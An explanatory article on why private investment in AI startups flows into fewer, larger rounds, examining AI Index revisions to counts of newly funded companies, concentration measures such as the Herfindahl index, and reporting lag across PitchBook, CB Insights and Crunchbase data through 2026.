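# Why private investment in AI startups goes into fewer, larger rounds, and whether fewer companies are being funded

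## What is a funding round, and what does it mean for investment to concentrate?

The AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University, said of 2020 that "more private investment in AI is being funneled into fewer startups." Private investment in AI grew by 9.3 percent that year, while the number of newly funded AI companies fell for the third year in a row. The sums have since become far larger, and AI companies took 82.7 percent of US venture money in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture investors. However, the databases differ on whether fewer companies are receiving the money.

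### How a startup raises money

A young company with large plans usually spends more than it earns, often for years, and it can cover the gap by selling part of itself. Each such sale is a funding round, in which the company issues new shares and receives the money that one or more investors pay for them. Venture capital is the branch of investing that specializes in these purchases, and rounds are listed as deals in venture capital databases.

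NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026) gives a simple example. An investor and a company agree that the company is worth $40 million before the investment, its pre-money valuation. The investor puts in $10 million, which brings the company's value to $50 million, its post-money valuation. The investor now owns 10/50 of the company, or 20 percent. The founders' share shrinks as a result, and it shrinks again at every later round.

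Investors normally get preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. The difference matters most when a company does badly, because preferred stock usually carries a liquidation preference, a right to be repaid before the common shareholders if the company is sold or closed. If the company above later sells for only $10 million and the preference equals the amount invested, the investor takes the whole sum and the founders, who own 80 percent, get nothing. In the earliest rounds, the investor and the company often postpone setting a price by signing a SAFE (a "simple agreement for future equity"), which entitles the investor to shares when the company next sells shares at a set price.

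Rounds follow a rough sequence. Seed money pays for a first product and the search for first customers. A Series A comes when the product is on the market and there is some evidence of demand. A lead investor sets the price and takes a seat on the board. Series B and C pay for expansion, and Series D and later rounds go to established companies that in the past could have listed on a stock exchange. In the United States in 2025, the median round was $3.8 million at seed, $15 million at Series A and $100 million at Series D or later.

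The labels have become less reliable, though. NVCA counts 14 seed or pre-seed rounds above $100 million in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a $2 billion "seed" round for Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers. A more reliable distinction is between a company's first financing (its first venture round) and its follow-on rounds (all later ones).

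Most venture investors invest other people's money. A venture firm raises a fund, which typically lasts ten years, from limited partners such as pension funds and university endowments. If a limited partner commits $10 million, the firm collects it in installments, mostly over three to five years, as it finds companies to back. The uncollected part is called dry powder. The firm usually charges about 2 percent of the committed money a year and keeps about 20 percent of the profits. If a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, the firm keeps roughly $40 million of the $200 million profit, and the limited partners receive the remaining $260 million.

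That cash arrives only at an exit, when a company lists on a stock market or another company buys it. Limited partners then use the proceeds to commit to new funds, so a shortage of exits eventually leaves less money for other startups. In a typical successful fund, one to three investments may bring in more than all the others together, so firms hold back part of each fund for follow-on rounds in the companies that seem to be winning. Corporations, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds also buy shares in startups directly.

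### What "private investment" includes

Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the AI Index, divides corporate investment in AI into four categories: private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Private investment, which means financing events such as venture rounds, made up $344.7 billion of the $581.7 billion total in 2025. Confusing private investment with the total can mislead, because the two can grow at different rates. In 2020 total corporate investment rose by 40 percent, mostly because spending on acquisitions more than doubled, while private investment rose by the 9.3 percent quoted above.

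The figure also excludes listed companies' spending on their own projects. It counts Google's purchase of new shares in a startup, for example, but not a data center Google builds out of its revenue. The Index's figures also leave out the Chinese state's "guidance funds", which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. PitchBook (2026), the data company behind NVCA's statistics, excludes financings that consist only of debt but includes rounds that mix debt with shares. Sales of existing shares from one holder to another don't belong in the total either, because they bring the company no new money.

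Even a correctly classified round may contain less new money than its headline amount. Investors pay for many of the largest rounds in installments or count earlier commitments toward them. PitchBook gives the example of AI developer Anthropic, whose $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had already committed.

### Totals, counts and averages

One identity connects the money to the number of rounds:

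total money = number of rounds × mean round size

The mean round size is, by definition, the total invested divided by the number of rounds. Suppose a market has 1,000 rounds in one year with a mean of $10 million, for a total of $10 billion. The next year the total doubles to $20 billion while the number of rounds falls by a fifth, to 800. The mean rises to $25 million, or 2.5 times what it was, because 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5.

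Multiplying the number of funding events by their mean size gives total investment only if both figures cover the same events. Stanford HAI reports 5,505 private AI funding events worldwide in 2025 and a mean of $66.5 million, which multiply to about $366 billion. This is well above the published total of $344.7 billion because the count includes 324 events whose size was not disclosed. Multiplying the mean by the other 5,181 events gives the published total, apart from rounding.

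The identity is true by definition, so it can't explain why the mean round has grown. Companies of a given kind may be raising more than they used to, or the mix of companies may have changed. For example, the mean of eight seed rounds of $4 million and two late rounds of $100 million is $23.2 million. With six seed rounds and four late rounds of the same sizes, the mean is $42.4 million. It is higher only because the second group has more late-stage companies and fewer young ones.

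A single giant round can do the same thing, more violently. Here are ten invented rounds, in millions of dollars:

2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 20

The ten rounds add up to 100, so the mean is 10. The median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth rounds, is 9. If one of the two largest rounds grows from 20 to 920 and the others don't change, the total becomes 1,000 and the median is still 9. The mean rises to 100, which is far larger than nine of the ten rounds.

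Something similar happened in US rounds at Series D and later between 2024 and 2025. By NVCA's figures, the mean round more than doubled, from $213.4 million to $460.1 million, while the median grew by about a tenth, from $90.8 million to $100 million. Both growth rates accurately describe late-stage rounds that year, but the median shows the change in the typical round.

### Measuring concentration

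Investment is concentrated when a small share of the rounds accounts for a large share of the money. There are several ways to measure this, and the ten rounds are enough to compare them.

| | Before the giant round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Total money | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Mean round | $10 million | $100 million |
| Median round | $9 million | $9 million |
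| Top-five share | 78% | 97.8% |
| Share in mega-rounds | 0% | 92% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.142 | 0.847 |

The top-five share is the fraction of the money that went to the five largest rounds. It is high even in the first column because five rounds are half of all the rounds in this tiny market. In a market with thousands of rounds, five are a very small fraction, so even a 20 percent share would be remarkable. Some publications rank companies instead of rounds, which gives a higher figure when one company raises twice in a period. NVCA, for instance, reports that ten companies took 30 percent of US venture money in 2025.

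A mega-round is a funding round of $100 million or more. In the United States in 2025, mega-rounds made up 3.2 percent of deals and 67 percent of the money invested. These shares are easy to compute and explain, but the $100 million threshold is fixed, so inflation alone will move more rounds above it over time.

The Herfindahl index avoids any cutoff. It takes each round's share of the total, squares it and adds up the squares:

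H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Ten equal rounds would give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, the lowest possible value for ten, and a single round taking everything would give 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal rounds that would be just as concentrated, which is about seven for the first column and 1.2 for the second. Squaring the shares gives the largest rounds nearly all the weight, so the nine smaller rounds in the second column together contribute only 0.001 of the 0.847.

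All of these measures are shares, and the share going to smaller rounds can fall even when the amount they receive doesn't. In the example, the nine smaller rounds received $80 million both before and after, but their share of the total dropped from 80 percent to 8. The real market has come close to this. According to PitchBook, rounds under $100 million received 33.1 percent of US venture money in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026. In dollars, that is roughly $105 billion for all of 2025 and $51.4 billion for half of 2026, almost the same pace.

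The measures are also poor at detecting the other half of the 2021 observation, the fall in numbers. Deleting the two smallest rounds from the second column removes a fifth of the rounds, but the share in mega-rounds only moves from 92 to 92.5 percent and the Herfindahl index from 0.847 to 0.856. The median rises from $9 million to $11 million, although no company has raised more money. So a rising median may mean that typical companies are getting more money, that the smallest rounds have disappeared, or that the database has not recorded them yet.

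### Four ways of counting

Published statistics contain at least four different counts that could show whether fewer companies are getting money. For example, three companies might raise money in the same year. Company A raises its first round, a $3 million seed, in February and a $15 million Series A in October. Company B, which has had venture investors for years, raises a Series C. Company C raises its first venture money, $300,000.

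Three companies received funding across four rounds, and two of them, A and C, received it for the first time. A database that excludes any company below $1.5 million would count only A as newly funded.

The AI Index uses that last threshold. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), which republishes the series, describes it as covering AI companies that received more than $1.5 million, not adjusted for inflation, and notes that companies count as AI based on keyword searches of their descriptions and websites. The 2021 edition of the AI Index used a threshold of $400,000. Raising the threshold removes small startups from the count, but keeping it fixed as prices rise lets a few more in each year. On the natural reading of "newly funded", Company C would also enter the series late, in the year it crossed the threshold.

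The AI Index did not distinguish between these counts in 2021. Its chart showed "newly funded" companies, but the accompanying text referred to "companies funded" and "funded AI startups". The number of newly funded companies can fall while the total number of companies funded rises. Suppose 100 companies raise their first money in one year, 90 in the next and 80 in the year after, and every one of them raises again each year. Newly funded companies fall from 100 to 80, while companies funded rise from 100 to 270. The gap would be smaller in practice because some startups fail and others go two years between rounds, but it is likely in a young industry where the number of surviving companies is growing.

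For the same reason, it makes no sense to divide total investment by the number of newly funded companies. For 2025 that would give nearly $100 million per company, but the total includes a $40 billion round for OpenAI, which had already had investors for years.

It is also unclear how strictly the Index applies the word "newly". Stanford HAI reports 3,499 newly funded companies in 2025 against 5,505 funding events, or 64 for every 100. In US venture capital as a whole, NVCA counts 4,778 first financings against 15,352 deals, or 31 for every 100. The difference may arise because AI is a younger field than most and the databases have different rules, but its size is a reason not to treat the Index's series as a stand-in for first financings.

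The sentence from 2021 therefore raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is why rounds grew, especially the largest ones. The second is whether fewer AI companies are getting funded, and the natural place to start is the data series behind the original claim, which peaked in 2017.

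## Did the number of newly funded AI companies fall between 2017 and 2021?

The figures Stanford published at the time show a steep fall, but those in the 2025 edition of the AI Index show the number nearly doubling, from 983 companies in 2017 to 1,876 in 2021, with one small dip in 2019. Quid, a data analytics company, produced both counts by searching a large database of company profiles for AI firms.

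### The decline as first reported

The number of newly funded AI companies peaked in 2017 and fell in each of the next three years, according to the 2021 edition of the AI Index, which covered 2015 to 2020. Private investment kept growing. It rose by 59.0 percent in 2018, the largest rise in the years covered, then by only 5.7 percent in 2019 and 9.3 percent in 2020, when it reached a record of more than $40 billion.

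A year later the pattern seemed to be continuing. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) has 1,051 newly funded companies in 2019, 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021, a drop of 29 percent in two years. Private investment meanwhile doubled, from $46 billion in 2020 to $93.5 billion in 2021. (The foreword that Stanford HAI printed with the full report has $96.5 billion for 2021, but the growth rate beside it, 103 percent, only fits the lower figure.)

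The series had already shown a sign of instability, because its peak seemed to move from 2017 to 2018 between the 2021 and 2022 editions. The 2021 edition counted 2020 as the third year of decline, while the 2022 edition described 2021 as "the third year of a decline that started in 2018".

Other publications stated the finding more strongly. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* concluded from the figures that "fewer new companies are being created", although a company can exist for years before it raises money. *AI Progress Report* (2022), a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the number of newly funded companies fell from over 4,000 in 2017 to under 750 in 2021, a drop of more than 80 percent.

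The figure of 4,000 can't come from the 2022 edition, whose chart axis stops at 1,200. The DeepLearning.AI summary also puts 2020 investment at $42.2 billion, while the 2022 edition puts it at $46 billion. The summary probably combined older figures from the 2021 edition with newer ones, and the two editions set very different minimum investments for counting a company. If so, much of the apparent collapse comes from the change in that minimum.

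### The same years, counted again

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank's American arm, reprints the whole series from the 2025 edition of the AI Index. Here are the years in dispute:

| Year | 2022 edition | 2025 edition | Upward revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | no figure printed | 983 | – |
| 2018 | no figure printed | 1,234 | – |
| 2019 | 1,051 | 1,198 | 14% |
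| 2020 | 762 | 1,406 | 85% |
| 2021 | 746 | 1,876 | 151% |

Between 2019 and 2021, the older series falls by 29 percent and the newer one rises by 57 percent. As the last column shows, the 2022 edition's count was 88 percent of the later figure for 2019, 54 percent for 2020 and only 40 percent for 2021. Because the older series is missing more companies in the later years, it can show a decline even when the number of newly funded companies is rising.

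Much of this correction came within a year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists 1,669 newly funded companies worldwide for 2021, 124 percent more than the 746 in the 2022 edition. The counts for earlier years changed much less. Subtracting the 2022 count from the 2023 edition's ten-year total for the United States leaves 4,101 companies for 2013 to 2021, 27 percent more than the 3,234 in the 2022 edition.

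### What happened to the money and the rounds

Quid's broader data also raised the dollar totals. The total for private investment in 2021 rose from $93.5 billion to $125.4 billion, and the total for 2020 rose from $46 billion to $61.6 billion. Both increases are about 34 percent, so investment still doubled between the two years.

The 2022 and 2023 editions both sort the rounds of 2021 by size, which makes it possible to see what Quid added:

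| Size of round in 2021 | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 5 | 4 | −1 round |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 10 | 13 | +3 rounds |
| $100 million to $500 million | 235 | 277 | +18% |
| $50 million to $100 million | 194 | 277 | +43% |
| Under $50 million | 2,120 | 2,851 | +34% |
| Undisclosed | 395 | 598 | +51% |
| Total | 2,959 | 4,020 | +36% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the number of mega-rounds grew by 18 percent and the number of smaller rounds with a known size grew by 35 percent, as one would expect if large rounds are harder to miss. But the mean round, calculated as the total amount invested divided by the number of rounds of known size, barely changed, from $36.5 million to $36.6 million.

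The growth in large rounds looks solid. In the 2022 edition, mega-rounds increased from 97 in 2020 to 250 in 2021, and later data raised the 2021 figure. But the reported fall in the number of newly funded companies did not hold up in the later data.

The revision adds to the doubt about how strictly the Index applies the word "newly". For 2021, the 2022 edition had 25 newly funded companies for every 100 rounds, and the 2023 edition had 42. Quid added 1,061 rounds and 923 newly funded companies, nearly one company per round. Almost all the added rounds may have gone to companies that were new to the data, or Quid may have changed its rule for which companies count as newly funded, or moved some companies from one year to another. The published notes don't settle this.

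### What the methodology notes explain

Several things could make a count change after the fact, and the editions describe some of them openly.

Stanford HAI explains in the 2023 edition that reported investment for certain years is larger than in previous reports because Quid "continuously broadens the set of companies for which it tracks data". The database Quid uses held 3.6 million company profiles for the 2021 edition, over 6 million for the 2022 edition and over 8 million for the 2023 edition. Stanford HAI's explanation is about dollar totals. Applying it to the company counts requires a small inference, since a company has to be in the database before Quid can count it.

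A change of data suppliers is a less likely cause. In the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions, Quid took its company data from Capital IQ and filled the gaps from Crunchbase, a database with many early-stage startups. Our World in Data names the same two suppliers for the 2025 edition, and no edition reports a switch. Either supplier may still have improved its own records.

The minimum investment rose from $400,000 to $1.5 million between the 2021 and 2022 editions, which is one reason not to compare their counts. The increase can't explain why the count for 2021 went from 746 to 1,669 and then to 1,876, because all three figures use the $1.5 million minimum.

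The change also leaves a small part of the original claim untested. Suppose 1,000 companies a year raise more than $1.5 million, while the number raising between $400,000 and $1.5 million falls from 800 to 400. The total drops from 1,800 to 1,400 with the lower minimum but stays at 1,000 with the higher one. The 2025 series shows that the number of companies raising more than $1.5 million grew, but financings below that amount could still have become rarer after 2017.

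It is also unclear whether the $1.5 million minimum applies to a company's total investment or to a single investment. The 2022 edition describes companies that received more than $1.5 million "from 2013 to 2021", which sounds like a total over the whole period. Our World in Data's subtitle refers to "an investment of more than $1.5 million", which sounds like a single investment. The difference matters for recent years. If a startup raised $1 million in 2021 and $5 million in 2023, a minimum based on the running total would exclude it from the 2022 edition but include it in the 2025 edition. If Quid also assigns companies to the year of their first round, the 2021 count would then rise by one, even though no investment was reported late.

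### Deciding what an AI company is

Quid searches for the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning". Stanford HAI lists the same four terms in the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions, but the text that Quid searches can change because companies rewrite their websites. A firm that sold "predictive analytics" in 2019 and "AI" in 2023 could be added to a later edition along with its old funding rounds. It is unclear from the notes whether Quid searches current or archived descriptions, so this is a guess. If it did happen, the counts for past years would have risen just as AI became fashionable.

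A keyword search also doesn't distinguish companies that develop AI from those that only mention it. The largest private AI investment of 2022 in Stanford HAI's data was a $2.5 billion round for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. That round and a second one of $1.1 billion made up 27 percent of the private AI investment recorded for China that year. A carmaker that works on automated driving arguably belongs in the data, but the decision to include one can change a country's total by billions of dollars.

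The AI Index team knew about this problem before it published the 2021 finding. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarized a workshop that the Index held at Stanford in October 2019 with more than 150 experts. The participants struggled to define an AI company. Susan Woodward of Sand Hill Econometrics, which measures venture returns, asked whether the term covers companies that produce AI tools, companies that use them, or both.

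Quid also limited its search results to 7,000 companies, using an algorithm to keep the most relevant if it found more. For the 2021 edition it found 7,500 and dropped one in fifteen. The 2022 and 2023 editions give the same two numbers, although the minimum investment had nearly quadrupled and the database had more than doubled. The 15 countries listed in the 2023 edition also add up to 9,231 newly funded companies for 2013 to 2022, which is above the limit. Either some companies appear more than once, or the note about 7,000 companies was out of date. I lean toward the second, which is a reason to treat the other notes with some caution too.

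### How reporting lag can create a decline

Reporting lag is the delay between when a round closes and when it appears in a database. A $500 million round usually makes the news immediately, while a $2 million round may go unreported until the company hires, updates its website or raises money again.

To see how this affects the statistics, suppose the market is the same every year: 1,000 companies raise one round each, with 950 small rounds of $4 million and 50 large ones of $100 million. The true annual total is $8.8 billion, and the mean round is $8.8 million. Suppose also that the database records all the large rounds immediately but only 70 percent of the small ones within the year.

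| | True figures | Recorded within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Small rounds | 950 | 665 |
| Large rounds | 50 | 50 |
| All rounds | 1,000 | 715 |
| Total money | $8.8 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Mean round | $8.8 million | $10.7 million |
| Share of money in large rounds | 57% | 65% |

Anyone comparing the latest year with a complete earlier one would wrongly conclude that the number of funded companies had fallen by 28.5 percent, the mean round had grown by 22 percent and investment had become more concentrated.

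The database may also take several years to add the missing rounds. Suppose it has 80 percent of the small rounds after one more year, 90 percent after two and all of them after three. The chart for the last four years would then show 1,000, 905, 810 and 715, falling three years in a row even though the true number was the same every year.

This looks so much like the finding of 2021 that lag seems the obvious explanation. The notes never mention it, though, and there is a way to test it. If lag were a regular feature of Quid's data, the newest year in every edition would start out far too low. Here are the first published counts and what became of them:

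| Year | First published | One year later | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 746 | 1,669 | 1,876 |
| 2022 | 1,392 | about 1,289 | 1,601 |
| 2023 | 1,812 | 1,891 | 1,891 |
| 2024 | 2,049 | about 2,050 | 2,049 |

I calculated the figures for 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 1,812 newly funded companies for 2023, up 40.6 percent from the year before, which implies about 1,289 for 2022. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives a 71 percent rise for 2025, which implies that the count hardly changed in 2024.

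The first count for 2021 was 40 percent of the figure in the 2025 edition, compared with 87 percent for 2022 and 96 percent for 2023. Ordinary lag should not vary this much. Lag also cannot explain why the figure for 2022 fell between the 2023 and 2024 editions, so Quid must also have removed or reclassified some companies. If the minimum sum applies to a company's running total, that would also lower the count for the newest year in every edition, so this interpretation has the same difficulty explaining the variation.

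I suspect that lag played some part and that the 2022 edition also had a separate problem, probably thin coverage of young companies that Quid fixed when it expanded the database. That would explain why the revisions were so large for 2020 and 2021 and so much smaller afterwards. This explanation is tentative because Stanford HAI has not published a company-by-company account of the revision.

### Newly funded companies are only some of the recipients

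Even if the AI Index's first figures had been right, they would not have shown that the money went to fewer companies. The investment total includes follow-on rounds, but the count of newly funded companies leaves out most of the companies that raise them.

In the main findings of the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI mistakenly cited the fall from 762 to 746 newly funded companies as evidence that "investment concentration intensified." But the economy chapter of the same report shows that the number of funding rounds rose 12 percent, from 2,638 to 2,959. The number rose in every size class, even for rounds under $50 million, which rose slightly from 2,102 to 2,120.

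Fewer companies could still have raised money in 2021 than in 2020, even though the number of rounds grew by 12 percent, if the average funded company raised more than 12 percent more rounds. This is possible because companies often returned to investors quickly during the 2021 boom, but the count of newly funded companies provides no evidence that it happened.

The growth of the mean round does not show that fewer companies were funded either. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about hiring data, points out that a ratio can rise because its numerator grew or because its denominator shrank. In the 2022 edition, the mean AI round grew by 81.1 percent only because the total invested grew by 103 percent, while the number of rounds of known size grew by 12 percent.

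Ray Perrault, a co-director of the AI Index, told Tech Brew at the time that investment was going "in bigger chunks to more mature firms", and that the figures did not make clear how easily small startups could get funded. The large increase in mega-rounds supports the claim about bigger chunks. Because total investment is growing, the share going to mature firms and the number of startups funded can both rise.

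### When did money rise while the count fell?

The year-by-year comparison below uses revised figures. The company counts come from the 2025 edition, and the dollar totals up to 2022 come from the 2023 edition, which has the most detailed revision for those years. Because the editions differ, the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact percentage.

| Year | Newly funded companies | Change | Private investment | Change |
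|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,234 | +26% | $43.1 billion | rose |
| 2019 | 1,198 | −3% | $55.1 billion | +28% |
| 2020 | 1,406 | +17% | $61.6 billion | +12% |
| 2021 | 1,876 | +33% | $125.4 billion | +103% |
| 2022 | 1,601 | −15% | $91.9 billion | −27% |
| 2023 | 1,891 | +18% | – | fell |
| 2024 | 2,049 | +8% | about $150 billion | rose |

The years before 2018 don't matter for this question, because the count rose in every one of them, from 495 in 2013 to 983 in 2017. (The 2024 dollar figure is what the 2025 total and its growth rate imply.)

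Only 2019 fits the pattern that the AI Index described, in which investment rises while the number of newly funded companies falls. The number fell by just 36 that year, and the 2022 and 2025 editions differ by 147 in their counts for 2019, so it is uncertain whether it fell at all. In the revised figures for 2020, the year that prompted the original claim, both investment and the number of companies rose.

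The number of newly funded companies fell much more clearly in 2022, by 275, but investment fell as well. Stanford HAI also recorded 12 percent fewer rounds that year, so the contraction was general. In 2023 the two measures again moved in opposite directions, but this time investment fell further while the number of newly funded companies rose by 18 percent.

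## What have company counts and round sizes done since 2022?

Rounds have become much larger since 2022, and the largest have grown the most. The trend in counts is less clear. More AI companies were newly funded in 2025 than in any earlier year covered by the AI Index, and US venture deals of all kinds have become more numerous since 2024. Worldwide, though, there are far fewer venture deals than in 2022. Reports in 2026 described a further steep fall, but most of it is probably due to reporting lag.

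### The main databases compared

CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) covers share purchases in private companies worldwide, across all sectors, up to March 2026. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, gives CB Insights' figures up to September. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) is the fullest source for the United States.

The public sees Crunchbase's and KPMG's data mostly through press reports. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) cover venture funding worldwide. Chittum's *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (2026) reports Crunchbase's count of US Series A rounds.

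| Source | What it counts | Where and when | Money | Number | AI share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quid, via Stanford HAI | Private investment in AI companies with over $1.5 million in funding | World, 2025 | $344.7 billion | 5,505 funding events; 3,499 newly funded companies | All of it |
| PitchBook, via NVCA | Venture deals in all sectors, with an estimate for late reports | US, January to September 2026 | $515.8 billion | About 14,700 deals | 82.7% |
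| CB Insights, via Kommersant | Equity deals in all sectors | World, January to September 2026 | $698.3 billion | About 23,500 deals | 71% |
| Crunchbase, via International Business Times | Venture funding in all sectors | World, third quarter of 2026 | – | – | Almost two thirds |
| Crunchbase, via Chittum | Series A rounds | US, January to October 2026 | $42 billion | On pace for about 1,200 a year | – |
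| KPMG, via Financial News | Venture investment in all sectors | World, third quarter of 2026 | $170.9 billion | – | – |

(The PitchBook count adds the estimates for the first half and the third quarter, and the 71 percent comes from dividing CB Insights' AI total by its overall total.)

The databases differ even on the most famous rounds. In the first quarter of 2026, CB Insights listed a $7.5 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) put xAI's raise at $20 billion. CB Insights also reported a lower world total for that quarter, $285.6 billion, compared with about $329 billion implied by KPMG's figure for the Americas ($270.1 billion, or 82 percent of the total). A change within one database is therefore more informative than a difference between two, which may only reflect their rules.

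### AI companies: more of them, in larger rounds

Newly funded AI companies rose 71 percent in 2025, while private investment in AI rose 127.5 percent. Both halves of the 2021 observation can be checked against Stanford HAI's breakdown by size:

| Size of round | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 15 | 28 | +87% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 146 | 286 | +96% |
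| $50 million to $100 million | 197 | 373 | +89% |
| Under $50 million | 2,951 | 4,464 | +51% |
| Undisclosed | 209 | 324 | +55% |
| Total | 3,538 | 5,505 | +56% |

Every size class grew, and the classes above $50 million mostly grew fastest. The table fits Stanford HAI's description of the market as "expanding in breadth but even more so in concentration". But the increase in the number of rounds contributed slightly more to the rise in total investment than the increase in their size did. The number of rounds of known size rose by a factor of 1.56 and the mean round by a factor of 1.46, to $66.5 million, which multiply to give the 2.28-fold rise in the total.

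Without OpenAI's $40 billion round, the mean for 2025 would be $58.8 million, 29 percent above the 2024 figure instead of 46 percent.

The money is also narrower than the list of companies. Companies in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, took $170.9 billion, about half of all private AI investment. Only 311 of the 3,499 newly funded companies, or 9 percent, belonged to that group. (Much of the $170.9 billion went to companies that already had investors.)

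Some companies may have entered the AI count only by changing their descriptions, which could explain part of the rise in US AI deals and part of the fall in other deals. PitchBook and NVCA counted 5,248 deals by AI companies in 2021, or 27 percent of the US total, and 6,827 in 2025, or 43 percent. Over the same period, recorded deals outside AI fell 38 percent, from about 14,450 to about 8,900.

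Some of that is surely a real shift of interest toward AI, and some is probably relabeling, but the data can't separate the two. They do show that American venture capital is funding fewer companies outside AI, though not fewer AI companies.

### The US deal count, recorded and estimated

The number of US deals reached 19,699 in 2021 and fell to about 15,400 in 2024. It rose to an estimated 16,348 in 2025, according to PitchBook and NVCA. There were 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, and NVCA reports another 5,012 in the third quarter. That is about 4,900 deals a quarter in 2026, 20 percent more than in 2025 and almost as many as in 2021.

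PitchBook's estimate includes an allowance for deals that have closed but that it has not found yet, because small rounds come to light late. The allowance is large for recent months. In the first half of 2026, AI companies closed 3,258 recorded deals, or 43.2 percent of all recorded deals, which implies a total of about 7,540 recorded deals. The published estimate for all deals is 28 percent higher.

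This correction determines whether the 2026 estimate for AI deals is lower or higher than the 2025 count. Doubling the 3,258 recorded deals gives about 6,500 for the year, 5 percent fewer than in 2025. If AI deals need the same 28 percent allowance as other deals, the annual pace is about 8,300, or 22 percent more than in 2025.

The allowance can also be too large. PitchBook and NVCA estimated 17,021 deals for 2025 in the *Venture Monitor* with data to March 2026, then cut the estimate to 16,348 three months later. NVCA's *Yearbook* gives 15,352 deals for the same year, apparently without the allowance. But even if the 2026 estimates are 10 percent too high, there would still be about 8 percent more deals per quarter than in 2025.

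The March edition also reports that the number of deals rose in 2025, with the strongest growth at the early stage. These counts contradict a sentence on the same pages, "VC dollars are flowing to fewer companies in larger amounts", if it is read as a statement about how many companies raise money. The sentence is accurate about where most of the dollars go.

### First financings, Series A and later rounds

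First financings are the closest measure in the data of new companies entering the market. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* reports 5,722 in the United States in 2021, 4,674 in 2023 and 4,679 in 2024. There were 4,154 in the first nine months of 2025, an annual pace of 5,539. At the end of 2025, NVCA expected the final count for the year to come close to the 2021 high.

PitchBook and NVCA estimate that there were 5,674 first financings in the first half of 2026, about as many as in all of 2021, and they expect more than 10,000 for the year. The estimate is somewhat doubtful because it would make first financings 59 percent of US deals, up from about 30 percent in both 2021 and 2024.

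It would also leave fewer than 4,000 follow-on rounds in the half-year, against roughly 10,800 in all of 2025. Such a drop isn't very plausible during the richest half-year in the history of venture capital. J.P. Morgan's commentary in the March edition had called first-time financings "steady but relatively subdued". First financings do seem to have risen since 2024, but a doubling still needs to be confirmed by recorded deals.

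The number of Series A rounds has hardly changed since 2023. Chittum reported that from 2023 to 2025, US startups raised an average of 1,200 Series A rounds a year of at least $1 million each, and that the 2026 count is within about 100 of that. Series A funding, however, reached $42 billion in the first ten months of 2026, 60 percent more than a year earlier and almost double the amount in 2023.

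The number of rounds is flat, so nearly all of the increase must come from their size. Ten months at this pace is about 1,000 rounds, so the mean is around $42 million. PitchBook, which collects its data separately, has a similar mean of $39.6 million for US Series A rounds in the first quarter. The median was $19.6 million. A few very large rounds raise the mean, such as the $870 million round that the AI infrastructure startup TypeSafe AI closed in October.

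More companies are starting, but about the same number reach Series A. A smaller fraction of startups could now be reaching that stage. The change could also be due to timing, because most companies that raised their first money in 2025 or 2026 have not had time to raise a Series A. Crunchbase's figures for 2027 and 2028 should show whether the fraction has fallen.

Older companies have had a harder time raising money. According to NVCA, 41 percent of American unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) had not raised money since at least 2022, so they don't appear in counts of recent deals. Some may not need new money, but many raised at the high valuations of 2021 and would struggle to match them.

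### Is the worldwide count still falling?

CB Insights' figures are the strongest evidence that fewer companies are being funded. Its worldwide count fell from 53,930 deals in 2022 to 42,019 in 2023 and 37,643 in 2024. The second quarter of 2026 had 7,086 deals, the fewest in over a decade, according to a summary of the data by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). Kommersant reported that the count was 23.2 percent lower than a year earlier in the third quarter and 18.1 percent lower over the first nine months.

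The second quarter's count of 7,086 was reported as a decade low, but the first count for the previous quarter was lower, at 6,599. Yet Foley & Lardner described the second quarter as down 11 percent. These figures are consistent only if CB Insights had by then raised its first-quarter count to about 8,000.

The annual figures changed in the same way. In its report on 2025, CB Insights said deals fell 17 percent that year. Three months later, it reported 37,643 deals for 2024 and 33,532 for 2025, a fall of 11 percent.

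A fairer test compares each quarter with others at the same age. The table does this with the published counts and, where the text says "about", with the counts that the published percentages imply:

| Quarter | First count | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | – | – | 8,127 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | 7,804 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 6,599 | about 8,000 | about 8,600 |
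| Second quarter of 2026 | 7,086 | about 8,000 | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 6,900 | – | – |

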